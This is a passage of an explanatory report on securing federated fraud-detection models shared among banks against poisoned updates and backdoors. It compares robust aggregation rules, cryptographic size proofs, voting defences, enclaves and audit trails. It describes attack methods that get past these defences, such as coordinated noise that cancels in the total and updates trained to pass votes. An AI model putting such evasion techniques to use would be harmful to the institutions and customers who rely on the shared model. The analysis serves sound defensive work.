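Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the backdoor works less than half the time. With eight attackers, the backdoor still worked on 14% to 36% of the images under the three successful combinations. A criminal gang might be satisfied if a third of its transfers passed. Accuracy on ordinary images was also lower, at 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for the undefended model with the same number of attackers.

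A member bank would be a weaker attacker than the one in these tests because, without help from the server, it cannot see the other banks' individual updates before sending its own. The results show how a rule might fail against a very well-informed attacker, but they may exaggerate how easily one bank could defeat it.

### Where trusted data could come from

FLTrust and fine-tuning gave some of the best results, but both need clean data at the server, which federated learning is supposed to do without. Fang and colleagues call this requirement impractical because the server can hardly know what the participants' data looks like, and holding such data may harm privacy. Mouri and colleagues say the requirement violates a basic principle of federated learning, though they still recommend FLTrust. The privacy objection is weaker if the banks supply only a small sample without names.

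Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a trusted participant, from public sources or from users who agree to share it. Each has drawbacks for banks:

- A retail bank's payments would make honest updates from a corporate bank look wrong, and a corrupt analyst at the bank that supplies the data could distort the standard for everybody.
- Artificial payments, like those in most of the trials so far, contain only the frauds their makers thought of.
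- Customers who volunteer their records are unlikely to include many money launderers.

A more promising source might be a joint sample of a few thousand payments from each bank. An attacker's bank would contribute too, but people could take the time to examine its payments once, which they cannot do with a new update every round. The consortium would have to keep adding recent frauds, or FLTrust would continue to give low scores to whichever bank found them first.

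The sample must also be large enough to contain frauds. Mouri and colleagues gave their server 100 examples. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, as in the simulation by Roth and colleagues, 100 random payments would contain 0.5 frauds on average. Fenaux and colleagues used about 4% of the training data for fine-tuning. The same share of the million payments in Roth and colleagues' simulation would be 40,000 payments with about 200 frauds, or 50 for each of the four kinds.

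The server could include more frauds in its sample than random selection would, but the sample would then no longer resemble the banks' data. Mouri and colleagues measured the effect of a skewed sample on the shopping records. When 10% of the trusted examples came from one group of customers, FLTrust reached 73.9% accuracy without an attack and lost 8.8 points under XFED. When 90% came from one group, accuracy without an attack fell to 60.2%, and the attack lowered it by another 17.1 points. A skewed sample therefore reduces accuracy even without an attack, and also weakens the defence. Even with the more skewed sample, FLTrust kept about 43% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.3% for plain averaging.

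Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to use trusted participants instead of trusted data. They assume that at least two participants are known to be honest, and the server uses the distance between those participants' updates to estimate how far apart honest updates normally are. It then tries to recover honest updates that a first pass rejected as outliers, which is what the specialist bank needs. But a consortium would have to trust two members completely, although either might have a bribed employee or a compromised software supplier. If both were retail banks, the distance between their updates would also be a poor guide to how far an honest corporate bank's update might be from either.

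## Checking updates that stay hidden

Median, Krum and FLTrust all require the server to see each bank's update. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the total. In the example of banks A, B and C, whose updates were 2, 5 and −40, it would see only −33. Encryption complicates even a simple size limit, as *ByzSFL* (2025) points out, because the server cannot measure the size of an encrypted update.

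The banks can measure their own updates instead, if they prove they did so honestly. Each bank proves that its hidden update obeys a published rule, for example that every number in it lies between −10 and 10. Bank C could not produce such a proof for −40. The server would know that C had broken the rule without learning what C had sent.

### Proving that a hidden number is small

The bank first commits to its update. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the number inside and the bank cannot change it afterwards. In a common scheme, a bank with the number w picks a random number r and publishes

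c = gʷ × hʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Take g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, which are far too small for real use. Bank A commits to its 2 with r = 3 and gets 2² × 3³ = 108, which leaves 16. Bank B commits to its 5 with r = 5 and gets 2⁵ × 3⁵ = 7,776, which leaves 2.

The server multiplies the two commitments and gets 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. A commitment to 7 with r = 8 is also 9, since 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 839,808 leaves the same remainder. Multiplying commitments therefore adds the numbers inside them, so the server can form a commitment to the total without opening the individual ones.

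Next, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 15, the bank can commit to its four binary digits. It then proves that the digits make up the number and that each digit d satisfies d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only when d is 0 or 1. To allow for negative numbers, the bank adds a constant first. The server checks every bank's proof and then combines the updates.

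### Size limits with RoFL

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds this kind of check into secure aggregation by using the masks as the random numbers r. Once the server knows the sum of the masks, it can open the commitment to the total but not any individual commitment.

RoFL can limit each number in an update or the norm of the whole update. For the norm, the bank also commits to the square of every number and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. This proof is not enough on its own because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 100, the square of 10 would count as 0, and a bank could pass off a large update as a tiny one. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each number is small.

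The server can set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update norms that the banks report. False reports have little effect on the median as long as most banks are honest. But in the earlier example of ten banks, the median is 0.02 and the limit would be 0.03, so the specialist bank would have to shrink its +0.30 update by 90% before it could prove that the update is within the limit.

The proofs are quick for a small model but slow for a large one. Proving a limit on each of 8,192 numbers took 5.5 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.57 seconds. A network with 30 inputs describing a payment and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons has about that many parameters. With 48 participants and a model of 273,000 parameters, one round took 21 seconds under ordinary secure aggregation and would have taken an estimated 2,250 seconds with norm proofs. Compressing the updates reduced this to 208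 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

The checks are meaningful only if the server follows the protocol. A bank can also disrupt RoFL by using masks that don't match its partners'. When the server detects that the masks don't cancel, it abandons the round and tries again with other participants. This is feasible in a large network of phones, but a consortium in which every bank joins every round has no other participants to use.

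### Backdoors that fit within the limit

Lycklama and colleagues also tested what a norm limit prevents. In each round, one attacker among 30 or 40 participants tried to plant a backdoor either for common inputs, such as an ordinary handwritten 7, or for rare ones, such as a 7 with a bar through it.

Without a limit on update size, a single enlarged update was enough to plant a backdoor. With the limit, single updates failed for both common and rare inputs. An attacker who joined every round stayed below 10% success with common inputs but slowly succeeded with rare ones. The backdoor for barred sevens worked half the time after 75 rounds, and one that made the model mistake a certain airline's planes for trucks reached the same rate after 500.

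The attacker did nearly as well by training normally on false labels as by crafting its updates, because the attack relies on the model's ability to learn rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm limit can stop such an attack without also preventing the model from learning unusual but honest data. For a fraud model, such data would include the new fraud that only the specialist bank has seen.

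They consider the danger small in practice because a phone is seldom selected many times in a row. In a consortium, only a short training run would limit a patient attacker in this way, and one bank in ten has more weight than the attacker in these tests. With common inputs, the success rate of the attack on digits stayed near zero when up to 6.6% of the participants in each round were malicious and exceeded half at 26.7%, and one bank in ten falls between those two levels.

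### Banks that check each other with EIFFeL

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets participants verify each other's updates. Each bank splits its update into shares and gives one to every other bank. Suppose bank A's update is the number 2. Bank A picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 2 and rises by 3 with each step. It sends the height after one step, 5, to the first bank, 8 to the second and 11 to the third. A single share reveals nothing about the update, because a line through that point could start anywhere, but any two shares determine the line and its starting point.

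Bank A splits its proof in the same way. The other banks run the check on their shares and publish partial results, which the server combines to decide whether the update passes. There are more shares than the server needs, so it can correct the results if a few banks lie. If an update fails, the banks leave its shares out of the sum, and the round can continue without it.

The number of liars must stay low. With n participants, the number of malicious ones, m, must satisfy

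m < ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A consortium of ten can tolerate two malicious banks and one of seven can tolerate one. With five or six banks, the formula allows none.

Privacy also depends on m, the number of attackers the banks prepare for, because any m + 1 shares reveal an update. If ten banks prepare for two attackers, any three of them can pool their shares and reconstruct another bank's update. When masks alone protect the updates, all nine other banks would have to collude. A larger m means more banks must collude, but the formula limits how large m can be.

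In return, EIFFeL can enforce many more rules than RoFL can enforce efficiently. It can test any property of a single update against public values, including whether the update points in roughly the same direction as one the server computed from trusted data. It cannot run Krum or the median, which compare the banks' updates with each other. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rules and set their thresholds using a public data set of 10,000 images. A consortium would have as much trouble finding such data for EIFFeL as for FLTrust.

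With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 numbers. For 10,000 numbers it took 20.5 seconds, and each participant transferred 132 megabytes. The main overhead grows with the number of participants multiplied by the number of attackers. That product is 1,000 in this test but only 20 for ten banks with two attackers, so a consortium might have about a fiftieth of the overhead. The researchers reached these update sizes by compressing updates from models with 60,000 to 273,000 parameters. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, checking hidden updates worked about as well as checking visible ones. On colour photographs, compression reduced accuracy by about 7%.

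### Later protocols

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) limits the size of updates as RoFL does, but can also drop a bad participant and carry on. Three of the four researchers work at J.P. Morgan. The protocol needs three exchanges of messages per training round, however many participants there are, whereas the best earlier system with the same guarantee needed 9 to 13 for a thousand participants. Fewer exchanges save less time among ten banks with reliable connections than among phones.

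Their guarantee is that malicious participants can influence the total only by misreporting their own input within the permitted range. The server must follow the protocol, though it may try to infer private data from what it receives. The parameters in the tests assume that at most 5% of participants are malicious, a limit that one malicious bank in a group of ten would exceed. Ma and colleagues also argue that RoFL's claimed privacy against a dishonest server is unproven once the size checks are added.

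*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026) separates an update's direction from its norm, or length. Participants scale the update to a standard length, commit to each of the resulting numbers, and commit separately to the original length. Each proof is tied to one session and one training round, so a bank can't pass a check by resubmitting an old proof.

*SLVR* (2025) comes closest to testing whether an update is useful. Several parties jointly compute on encrypted data to compare the updated model with the previous one on other participants' test records. An update that made the model worse at catching ordinary fraud would score badly, but a backdoor would go unnoticed unless the test records happened to contain the gang's trigger.

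### Correct, well formed and harmless

Descriptions of these systems use words like "verifiable" and "integrity" for three different properties:

- **The sum is correct** if the total equals the sum of the updates the banks submitted. A dishonest server could falsify it, and so could a bank with mismatched masks. *EIFL* (2026), from October, deals with a server that the participants do not trust.
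- **An update is well formed** if it obeys the published rule, such as a size limit.
- **An update is harmless** if it neither damages the shared model nor plants a backdoor in it.

Suppose the limit is −10 to 10 and honest training would have given bank C an update of 4.

| What happens | Sum correct | All updates well formed | All updates harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banks send 2, 5 and 4, and the server reports 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
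| C sends −40, and the server adds correctly | Yes | No | No |
| C sends −4 to weaken the model, and the server adds correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| C honestly finds a new fraud and sends 30 | Yes | No | Yes |

Cryptography can establish the first two properties because each is a statement about numbers, but harm depends on how those numbers affect future payments. The same −4 would be harmless if C were a corporate bank whose customers really behave differently.

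### An integrity tag designed for banks

*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, April 2026) describes a protocol that adds an integrity tag to each masked update. The server issues a random challenge with one number for each parameter. Each bank multiplies every number in its masked update by the corresponding number in the challenge, adds up the products and sends the result as its tag. Tags add up in the same way as updates, so the server can check the sum of the updates against the sum of the tags.

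In the earlier example, banks A, B and C sent masked updates of 27, 18 and 22, modulo 100. If the challenge is 3, their tags are 81, 54 and 66, which add up to 201, or 1 after wrapping. The masked updates add up to 67, and 3 × 67 is also 201, so the check succeeds. If someone changes B's 18 to 28 after B has computed its tag, the updates add up to 77. Since 3 × 77 = 231 wraps to 31 instead of 1, the server detects the change. The real protocol works modulo a prime of about 2⁶⁴, so a change made without knowing the challenge has almost no chance of passing the check.

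But C's 22 hides the poisoned −40, and its tag is correct, so the check passes. It would also have passed with an honest update of 4, for which C would have sent 66 with a tag of 98. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that the tags expose an update that doesn't match its tag, but not a harmful update that is arithmetically consistent.

The tag is weak evidence even of consistency, because the server has both the masked update and the challenge and could compute the tag without the bank's help. The authenticated connection that the protocol already assumes would also reveal changes made in transit. The security proof requires the bank to commit to its update before it learns the challenge, but in the steps that Panth and Nigam list, only the server makes a commitment. Even if the bank's commitment were added, C could still commit to a poisoned update. Unlike RoFL, the tag also doesn't limit the size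 of an update, so one bank could still replace the whole model.

Panth and Nigam tested the protocol on 284,807 real card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent, divided among ten simulated banks. The shared model caught 91.2% of the frauds, compared with an average of 68% for models trained separately. In their poisoning test, the server rejected a malformed update in the tenth round and training recovered. They did not test consistent but harmful updates. To catch these, they suggest applying a robust aggregation rule to the decrypted result. Such a rule needs more than one total to compare, and their protocol can supply several because it divides the banks into groups.

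### Totals for groups of three or four

If the masks cancel within each group, the server learns one total per group and can compare the totals. In the ten-bank example from the section on filters, eight banks send +0.02, the specialist sends +0.30 and the attacker sends −4.18. These banks could form two groups of three and one of four.

| Group | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary banks | 0.06 | 0.02 |
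| Two ordinary banks and the specialist | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Three ordinary banks and the attacker | −4.12 | −1.03 |

The server can leave out the last group and average the updates from the other six banks, which gives about 0.067 instead of −0.372. It loses three honest updates, but if it could see only a single total, it would have had to reject all nine. The specialist keeps its influence here because its group looks only slightly unusual. A second attacker in another group would leave one clean group out of three, so the server could no longer rely on the majority.

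Smaller groups also protect each bank's update less, because fewer members need to collude with the server to expose it.

| Grouping of ten banks | Members who must help the server expose another | Suspects after one bad round | Honest updates lost with the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Two groups of five | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Groups of three, three and four | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
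| No groups, every update visible | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The server can narrow down the suspects by forming new groups every round. An innocent bank has a 4/15 (about 27%) chance of sharing the attacker's group. If the attacker sends a conspicuous update each time, an average of 2.4 innocent banks remain under suspicion after one round, 0.64 after two and 0.17 after three. Three rounds would therefore identify the attacker at least 83% of the time. A subtler attacker, whose groups don't stand out, would take longer to find or might escape.

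Regrouping exposes honest banks by the same arithmetic. If A, B and C total 11 in one round, A, B and D total 8 in the next, and the updates have hardly changed, then C's update is about 3 higher than D's. Five groupings can give the server enough equations to solve for all ten updates. In practice updates do change, so the server would get only estimates. Panth and Nigam prove privacy only for a single round, although they reshuffle their groups each round. With fixed groups, the server could not combine totals like this, but it could also never tell which of the three or four banks in a group was the attacker.

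Panth and Nigam's formula assigns each bank to a group independently, so group sizes can vary. With ten banks and three groups, about one round in four would leave some bank alone in its group, with no mask to hide its update. Shuffling a list of the banks and cutting it into three nearly equal parts would avoid this.

They recommend groups of 20, in which 19 members would have to collude to expose the remaining member's update. A consortium of ten can't form even one such group. But it could use a single total and switch to group totals only if the shared model suddenly gets worse.

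### Noise as a defence

Differential privacy limits what a single contribution can change, which is useful against attackers as well as spies. A training procedure meets the standard if, for any set of possible results,

P(result with the contribution) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds the other way round. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The procedure achieves this by clipping contributions and adding random noise.

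If the guarantee covers everything a bank contributes, it also limits what a poisoned update can achieve. Suppose that, without C's updates, the shared model has a 1% chance of letting a gang's transfer pass. With ε = 1, C can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ, whatever it sends.

This protection damages the model more when the group is small. The noise must be comparable to the most that one bank can change the average, and it is added to every parameter separately. In a model with 10,000 parameters, if the noise on each is typically as large as one bank's maximum effect on the average, the overall norm of the noise is 100 times that effect. With ten banks of equal weight, this is ten times the clipping limit, and the noise obscures anything the banks have learned. With a thousand phones, it would be a tenth of the limit.

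Banks would more likely protect single records, which takes less noise. Each bank clips the effect of every payment during training and adds noise to the result. But a guarantee for one record gives little protection against an attacker who falsifies many, since ε grows with the number of false records. At ε = 1, five false records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. A bank that writes its own update can also skip the clipping and noise.

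Noise may help even without a useful guarantee, by making it harder for a model to memorise rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues expect this to weaken the backdoors that a norm limit misses. The noise would also make it harder for the model to learn the specialist's rare fraud.

### Noise as cover

Li, Wang and colleagues reported in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (June 2026) that noise can also help attackers. They simulated 120 participants, 30 of whom joined each round. Honest participants added noise to protect single records. The tests used handwritten digits, photographs and tweets, but no bank data. The server could see every update and ran one of six filters, including FLAME and Multi-Krum.

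Attackers who added the required noise weakened their backdoor, but their updates were harder to distinguish from honest ones, which were just as noisy. Leaving the noise out kept the backdoor at full strength but allowed several filters to detect the updates. The new attack, RING, coordinates the attackers' noise so that it cancels in the total. Suppose two attackers each want to contribute −1. One adds 6 and sends 5, and the other subtracts 6 and sends −7. Each number looks random, but they still add up to −2.

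Averaged over the filters and data sets in the main tests, with six attackers per round, RING's backdoors worked 90.3% of the time. Attackers who added ordinary noise reached 57.5%, and those who left it out 51.9%. The privacy setting was ε = 5 for digits and tweets and a much weaker 20 for photographs. The results for digits show how much depends on what the server can see:

| What the attackers do | 2 attackers, no filter | 6 attackers, no filter | 6 attackers, FLAME |
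|---|---|---|---|
| Add the required noise | 41% | 97% | 69% |
| Leave it out | 89% | nearly 100% | 11% |
| Coordinate it so that it cancels | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Under secure aggregation, the relevant columns are those without a filter. In those columns, attackers who add coordinated noise do no better than attackers who add none. RING mainly threatens a consortium that shows the server noisy updates in the hope of getting both privacy and filtering.

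The trick also needs at least two attackers in the same round. In a consortium of ten, this means two corrupt banks or a compromised supplier. Two attackers are easier to catch than four because each one's noise mirrors the other's. In tests on digits, with one of the filters in place, the attack's success rate was 4% for a pair and 93% for a group of four. A single dishonest bank can't use the trick, but it can still leave out its noise.

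Size proofs don't solve this problem, because the limit has to allow for the noise that honest banks add. Suppose an honest update has a norm of 1 before noise, and the bank adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each of 10,000 parameters. The noise has a norm of about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, so the limit must be a little above 10. An attacker who adds no noise can submit a harmful change ten times as large as an honest update before noise and still produce a valid proof.

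The server could instead check proofs on clipped updates without noise, then add noise to the total. The limit could then stay close to 1, but the server would already have seen the exact total, so the noise would no longer protect the banks' customers from the server. Li and colleagues tried to counter RING by having the server add noise on top of the participants' noise. The amount that cut the backdoor's success on digits from 99.9% to 42.5% also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing randomly among ten digits.

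## Checks made inside the banks

A server that receives only totals cannot detect which payments a poisoned model will let through, but the banks can partly check this themselves. Each bank can test the new shared model on its own past payments and report to the server only whether the model passed.

### Voting on each new model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) turns such tests into a vote. After each round, a group of participants tests the new shared model on their own data. If enough of them object, the server discards the model and goes back to the previous one. The scheme works under secure aggregation because the participants judge only the shared model.

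Participants vote on a new model based on its errors in each class rather than its overall accuracy. For each class, a participant counts the cases the model wrongly leaves out and those it wrongly includes, then calculates how much these errors have changed since the previous model. If the change doesn't fit the pattern of recent accepted models, the participant votes to reject the new one.

Suppose bank B keeps 100,000 payments out of training, 200 of them fraudulent. The last four shared models missed 46, 44, 43 and 41 of these frauds. If the next one misses 95, B objects, even though it does not know which bank caused the damage.

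A dishonest bank can also vote. If one of ten banks is dishonest, it could block every round when one objection is enough to reject a model, and it could get every poisoned model accepted when all ten banks must object. Any threshold from two to nine objections would prevent both if the honest banks always judged correctly, but a corporate bank may not notice damage that affects only card payments. Andreina and colleagues tested attacks designed to pass the vote and found that up to five of the ten voters failed to notice a poisoned model. They estimate that the vote could withstand three dishonest voters under those conditions.

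The experiments used photographs, with 100 participants, and handwriting, with 3,550. In each round, ten participants trained the model and ten voted on the result, while one attacker sent enlarged updates to plant a backdoor. When five objections were enough to reject a round and voters compared each new model with about 20 earlier ones, they caught every attack in the main tests and wrongly rejected at most 3% of honest rounds. When the server checked the photograph model without voters, using a small data set of its own, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. Each run included only three attacks, so the perfect detection rate is based on few cases.

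The comparison with earlier models is a problem for banks because it needs a long history. When the voters looked back over only about ten models, they missed every attack on the handwriting model. A new consortium that trains for only a few rounds would finish before it had enough history. Banks that regularly retrain the same model could build up that history over several months.

### Why a backdoor can pass the vote

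General damage to the model shows up when any bank tests it on ordinary payments. However, the banks' vote can miss a backdoor if no test payment contains the trigger, and so can recall and F1.

| Change in the shared model | Frauds missed in B's test, before and after | B's vote |
|---|---|---|
| A normal round of training | 41, then 40 | Accept |
| An untargeted attack | 41, then 95 | Reject |
| A backdoor for one odd kind of transfer | 41, then 41 | Accept |
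| Loss of a fraud pattern that only the specialist bank knows | 41, then 41 | Accept |

In the last row, the specialist bank would object, but the others would outvote it.

None of the voters in the photograph tests had a picture containing the trigger, a car in front of a striped background. They caught the backdoor because learning it also changed the model's errors on ordinary pictures. An attacker can try to hide this change by training its update to behave normally on its own clean data. Andreina and colleagues tested this, and the participants and the server voting together still caught every attack, because the attacker couldn't check how the model behaved on data the attacker didn't have.

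Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result in *CrowdGuard*. Their attacker trained its update to work as a backdoor while resembling an honest update, and it passed the vote. The backdoor then worked 80% of the time. The test may have put the vote at a disadvantage because it used a less mature model, whose errors still change a lot from round to round. The researchers were also comparing the vote with their own system. Their objection is still sound, because the vote depends on a side effect that the attacker is trying to remove.

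The side effect may be harder to notice in a fraud model. When a model sorts pictures into ten classes, each voter can watch twenty error counts. With only two classes, every missed fraud is also a transaction wrongly labelled "honest", so there are just two different counts. A bank could count errors separately for dormant accounts, new payees and large transfers. But if only four of its 200 test frauds involve dormant accounts, one extra miss raises that group's error rate by 25 percentage points, and the bank can't tell an attack from chance.

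### Testing parts of the total

When participants vote on the whole model, an attacker can also get everyone's work thrown away by poisoning every round. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by testing blends of similar updates. Participants report how each blend changes the model's loss, an error measure that also rises when the model becomes less sure of a correct answer. If a fraud's score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still raises an alarm, but the loss for that fraud rises from about 0.05 to 0.51. The server keeps the updates used in the better half of the blends.

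FLShield is one of the few such defences that researchers have tested on the Lending Club loans. Attackers made up 40% of the participants and relabelled one class of loan as another. Under plain averaging, the model correctly classified 48% of the loans in the attacked class. With FLShield it correctly classified 97%, about as many as when the researchers removed every poisoned update. FLShield did less well on the same loans against a backdoor split between several attackers.

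FLShield always discards about half of the updates, even if nobody attacks, so a consortium of ten could lose the updates from five honest banks, perhaps including the specialist. The server also has to see the updates to blend them, unless the consortium splits that job between two parties who don't collude.

Rieger and colleagues' CrowdGuard goes further by letting participants examine each other's models one by one. It compares the values inside the network as well as its final answers, because a backdoor has to change some of the internal values. In tests on images, it accepted every model in the first round of training, but after that it found every poisoned model and rejected no honest one. It worked even when ten participants each had a different class of picture and four of them were attackers.

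Banks would probably not let rivals study their models openly, so CrowdGuard runs these checks inside secure enclaves like those in Swift's design. Banks could use the same hardware for training.

### Proving which code produced an update

In remote attestation, an enclave uses a key protected by the chip to sign a fingerprint of the code it is running. Other parties can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they agreed on. Rieger and colleagues mention an earlier system, PPFL, that runs the whole process, including training, in enclaves. If each bank's enclave trained the model, masked the update and signed the result, the server could refuse anything without a valid signature, without ever seeing the unmasked update.

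| What a dishonest bank might do | Would attested training prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Send −4.18 without computing it from data | Yes |
| Multiply an honest update by ten | Yes |
| Leave out the agreed privacy noise | Yes |
| Train on 100,000 records but declare 900,000 | Yes, if the code counts the records |
| Copy every record eight times | Only if the code removes duplicates |
| Relabel frauds as honest payments | No |
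| Invent payments | No |

The checks in the first two rows matter most because they prevent an attacker from taking over the shared model in one round. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, modern attacks also optimise the update to get past common defences, and attested code would prevent that too. The attacker would have to fall back on data poisoning, which is slower.

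Attestation shows that a bank ran the agreed code, but that code may itself be harmful. If a software supplier inserted malicious code before the banks approved the product, all ten enclaves would correctly certify that version. To guard against this, the banks would need to review the source code and build the program from it themselves.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In a side-channel attack, another program on the same machine infers secret data by measuring how the enclave uses shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. A bank that obtained the enclave's signing key could sign a falsified update, though leaked customer data alone would not help it do so. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers by placing a home-made device, built from less than 1,000 dollars' worth of parts, between the processor and its memory.

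Chip makers generally don't promise that an enclave will protect against someone who can open the machine. That limit is reasonable for a cloud service, where the provider guards the building, but in a consortium the bank suspected of poisoning the model may own the building. The banks could put the enclaves in a neutral data centre, but they would then have to send their customer records off their own premises, even if encrypted.

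Enclaves also slow computation. Checking 20 models took Rieger and colleagues 29.5 seconds in an enclave, 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without one, and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. They did not measure how long training took, which needs far more computation.

### What an auditor could trace

Checking for false labels still requires access to the bank's files. An independent auditor could compare the training records with the payment system, complaints and the log of label changes, as far as data-sharing law allows. For labels based on American suspicious-activity reports, the consortium would have to rely on the bank's supervisor.

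Supervisors also have to protect what they collect, because a copy of a bank's updates and fraud labels would be a tempting target for thieves. In July 2026, the American federal agencies issued the *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (OCC, 2026). Each supervisor has authority only over its own banks, so none could inspect every member of an international consortium.

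If the updates were masked, an auditor could trace a bad model to a bank only if the members had kept the right records:

| Record | Keeper | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Every shared model and the votes on it | Server | When the harmful behaviour first appeared |
| Every masked update, signed by its sender | Server | What each bank sent, in masked form |
| The keys that generate the masks | Banks | The update behind a masked number |
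| Training data, code version and random seed | Bank | Whether the update came from that data |
| Log of label changes | Bank | Which account changed a label, and when |

If the police discover a laundering scheme whose transfers the shared model let through, the auditor runs those transfers on the stored models. The auditor tests the middle model first and halves the range each time, so finding the first of 80 models that lets the transfers through takes at most seven tests.

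The auditor then opens only the updates from that round. In the earlier three-bank example, banks A and B confirm the masks they shared with C, and the auditor removes these from C's masked 22 to recover its −40. C can't deny having sent that number unless it claims that both A and B are lying. (In the full protocol, the auditor would also have to remove C's second mask.)

Next, the auditor repeats C's training with the saved data, code and seed. If the result is 4, somebody replaced the update after training. If it is −40, the cause lies in the data, and the log may show which employee's account was used to relabel the frauds, though it may not show why. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. An intruder may also have used the employee's account.

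A saved update of 10,000 parameters takes up only about 40 kilobytes, although the saved training data is much larger. The main drawback of these records is that they make it possible to undo secure aggregation, so the banks must store their mask keys separately and release them only for a disputed round. The banks may also have to keep the records for years, because the damage from a poisoned credit model shows only when loans default. A slow attack is harder to trace, since the auditor might have to unmask updates from dozens of rounds to find small changes that all push the model in the same direction.

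*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) keeps the evidence on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can secretly rewrite. Participants publish their updates and sign their votes on them. This would make a poisoned update easy to trace, but every bank could study its rivals' updates.

### Supervisory rules in 2026

American banks have fewer written expectations to meet than they did a year ago. On April 17, 2026, the main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those from other companies. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

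A shared fraud detector falls within the guidance because it uses statistical methods to make estimates. But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to the accounting firm KPMG, regulators can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A consortium must therefore decide for itself whether to keep the records in the table above.

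The OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners in November. It covers artificial intelligence, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence". Examiners may consider whether a bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while keeping its critical services running, and whether its documentation is adequate. The framework is aimed mostly at generative AI and agents, and ordinary fraud and credit models stay under the April guidance. Newsroom America reported that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

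State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). How strict federal examiners should be is disputed. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

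European rules bind banks more tightly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage their technology risks, test their systems and report major incidents. If an outside technology supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access and audit, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the supplier. A company that runs the server would probably count as such a supplier. But an inspector who used these rights to examine the server's logs would find only masked updates, unless the banks had kept the keys.

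Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model-risk principles to banks that calculate their capital needs with internal models. It expects these banks to have their models independently validated and to have procedures for models that perform badly.

An audit might involve several suppliers. For Swift's trial, PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* named Google Cloud, Rhino Health (the supplier of the training platform) and Capgemini (which would integrate it). The contracts would have to specify which supplier keeps which logs.

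### Relying less on the shared model

A bank that keeps a model trained only on its own data can limit the damage from an attack it fails to detect. This local model must not start from the shared one, or it could inherit a backdoor.

The shared model in the earlier example caught 160 of 200 frauds and raised 240 false alarms. Suppose the bank's local model catches 110 frauds, ten of which the shared model misses, and raises 200 false alarms, 80 of which the shared model also raises. If the bank investigates every payment that either model flags, it catches 170 frauds and has 360 false alarms. It must examine 130 more payments than with the shared model alone to find ten more frauds, but it still catches 110 frauds if an attack stops the shared model from flagging anything.

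The local model is not affected by a backdoor planted at another bank, but it may be unable to detect the fraud that the backdoor conceals. It also offers no protection at the bank where the corrupt employee works, because that employee may have tampered with both models. The bank has to maintain and validate two models instead of one.

Staged release limits how many payments a new model can affect at first. A bank might have the model score payments without using the scores, then let it decide on 5% of payments, and then on all of them. If that 5% is 5,000 payments a day and ten are fraudulent, a healthy model with 80% recall should catch about eight of the ten. A single day with only six caught is weak evidence of damage, since a healthy model would catch six or fewer about one day in eight, but catching only 60 of 100 over ten days would be strong evidence.

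The trial delays the full release of a new model, because customers may take weeks to report a fraud. Meanwhile, the old model, which has not been trained on the newest frauds, handles the other 95% of payments. A backdoor could also go unnoticed in the trial if the gang waited for the full release before using it.

In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, the server rolls back to the last approved model whenever the participants' average loss rises by more than 25%. The test used artificial data and 12 participants, one of whom sent random noise. Plain averaging failed completely, but with rollback accuracy approached 80%, the level reached without an attack. After a severe attack, training sometimes did not recover on its own, even if the previous several rounds had gone well.

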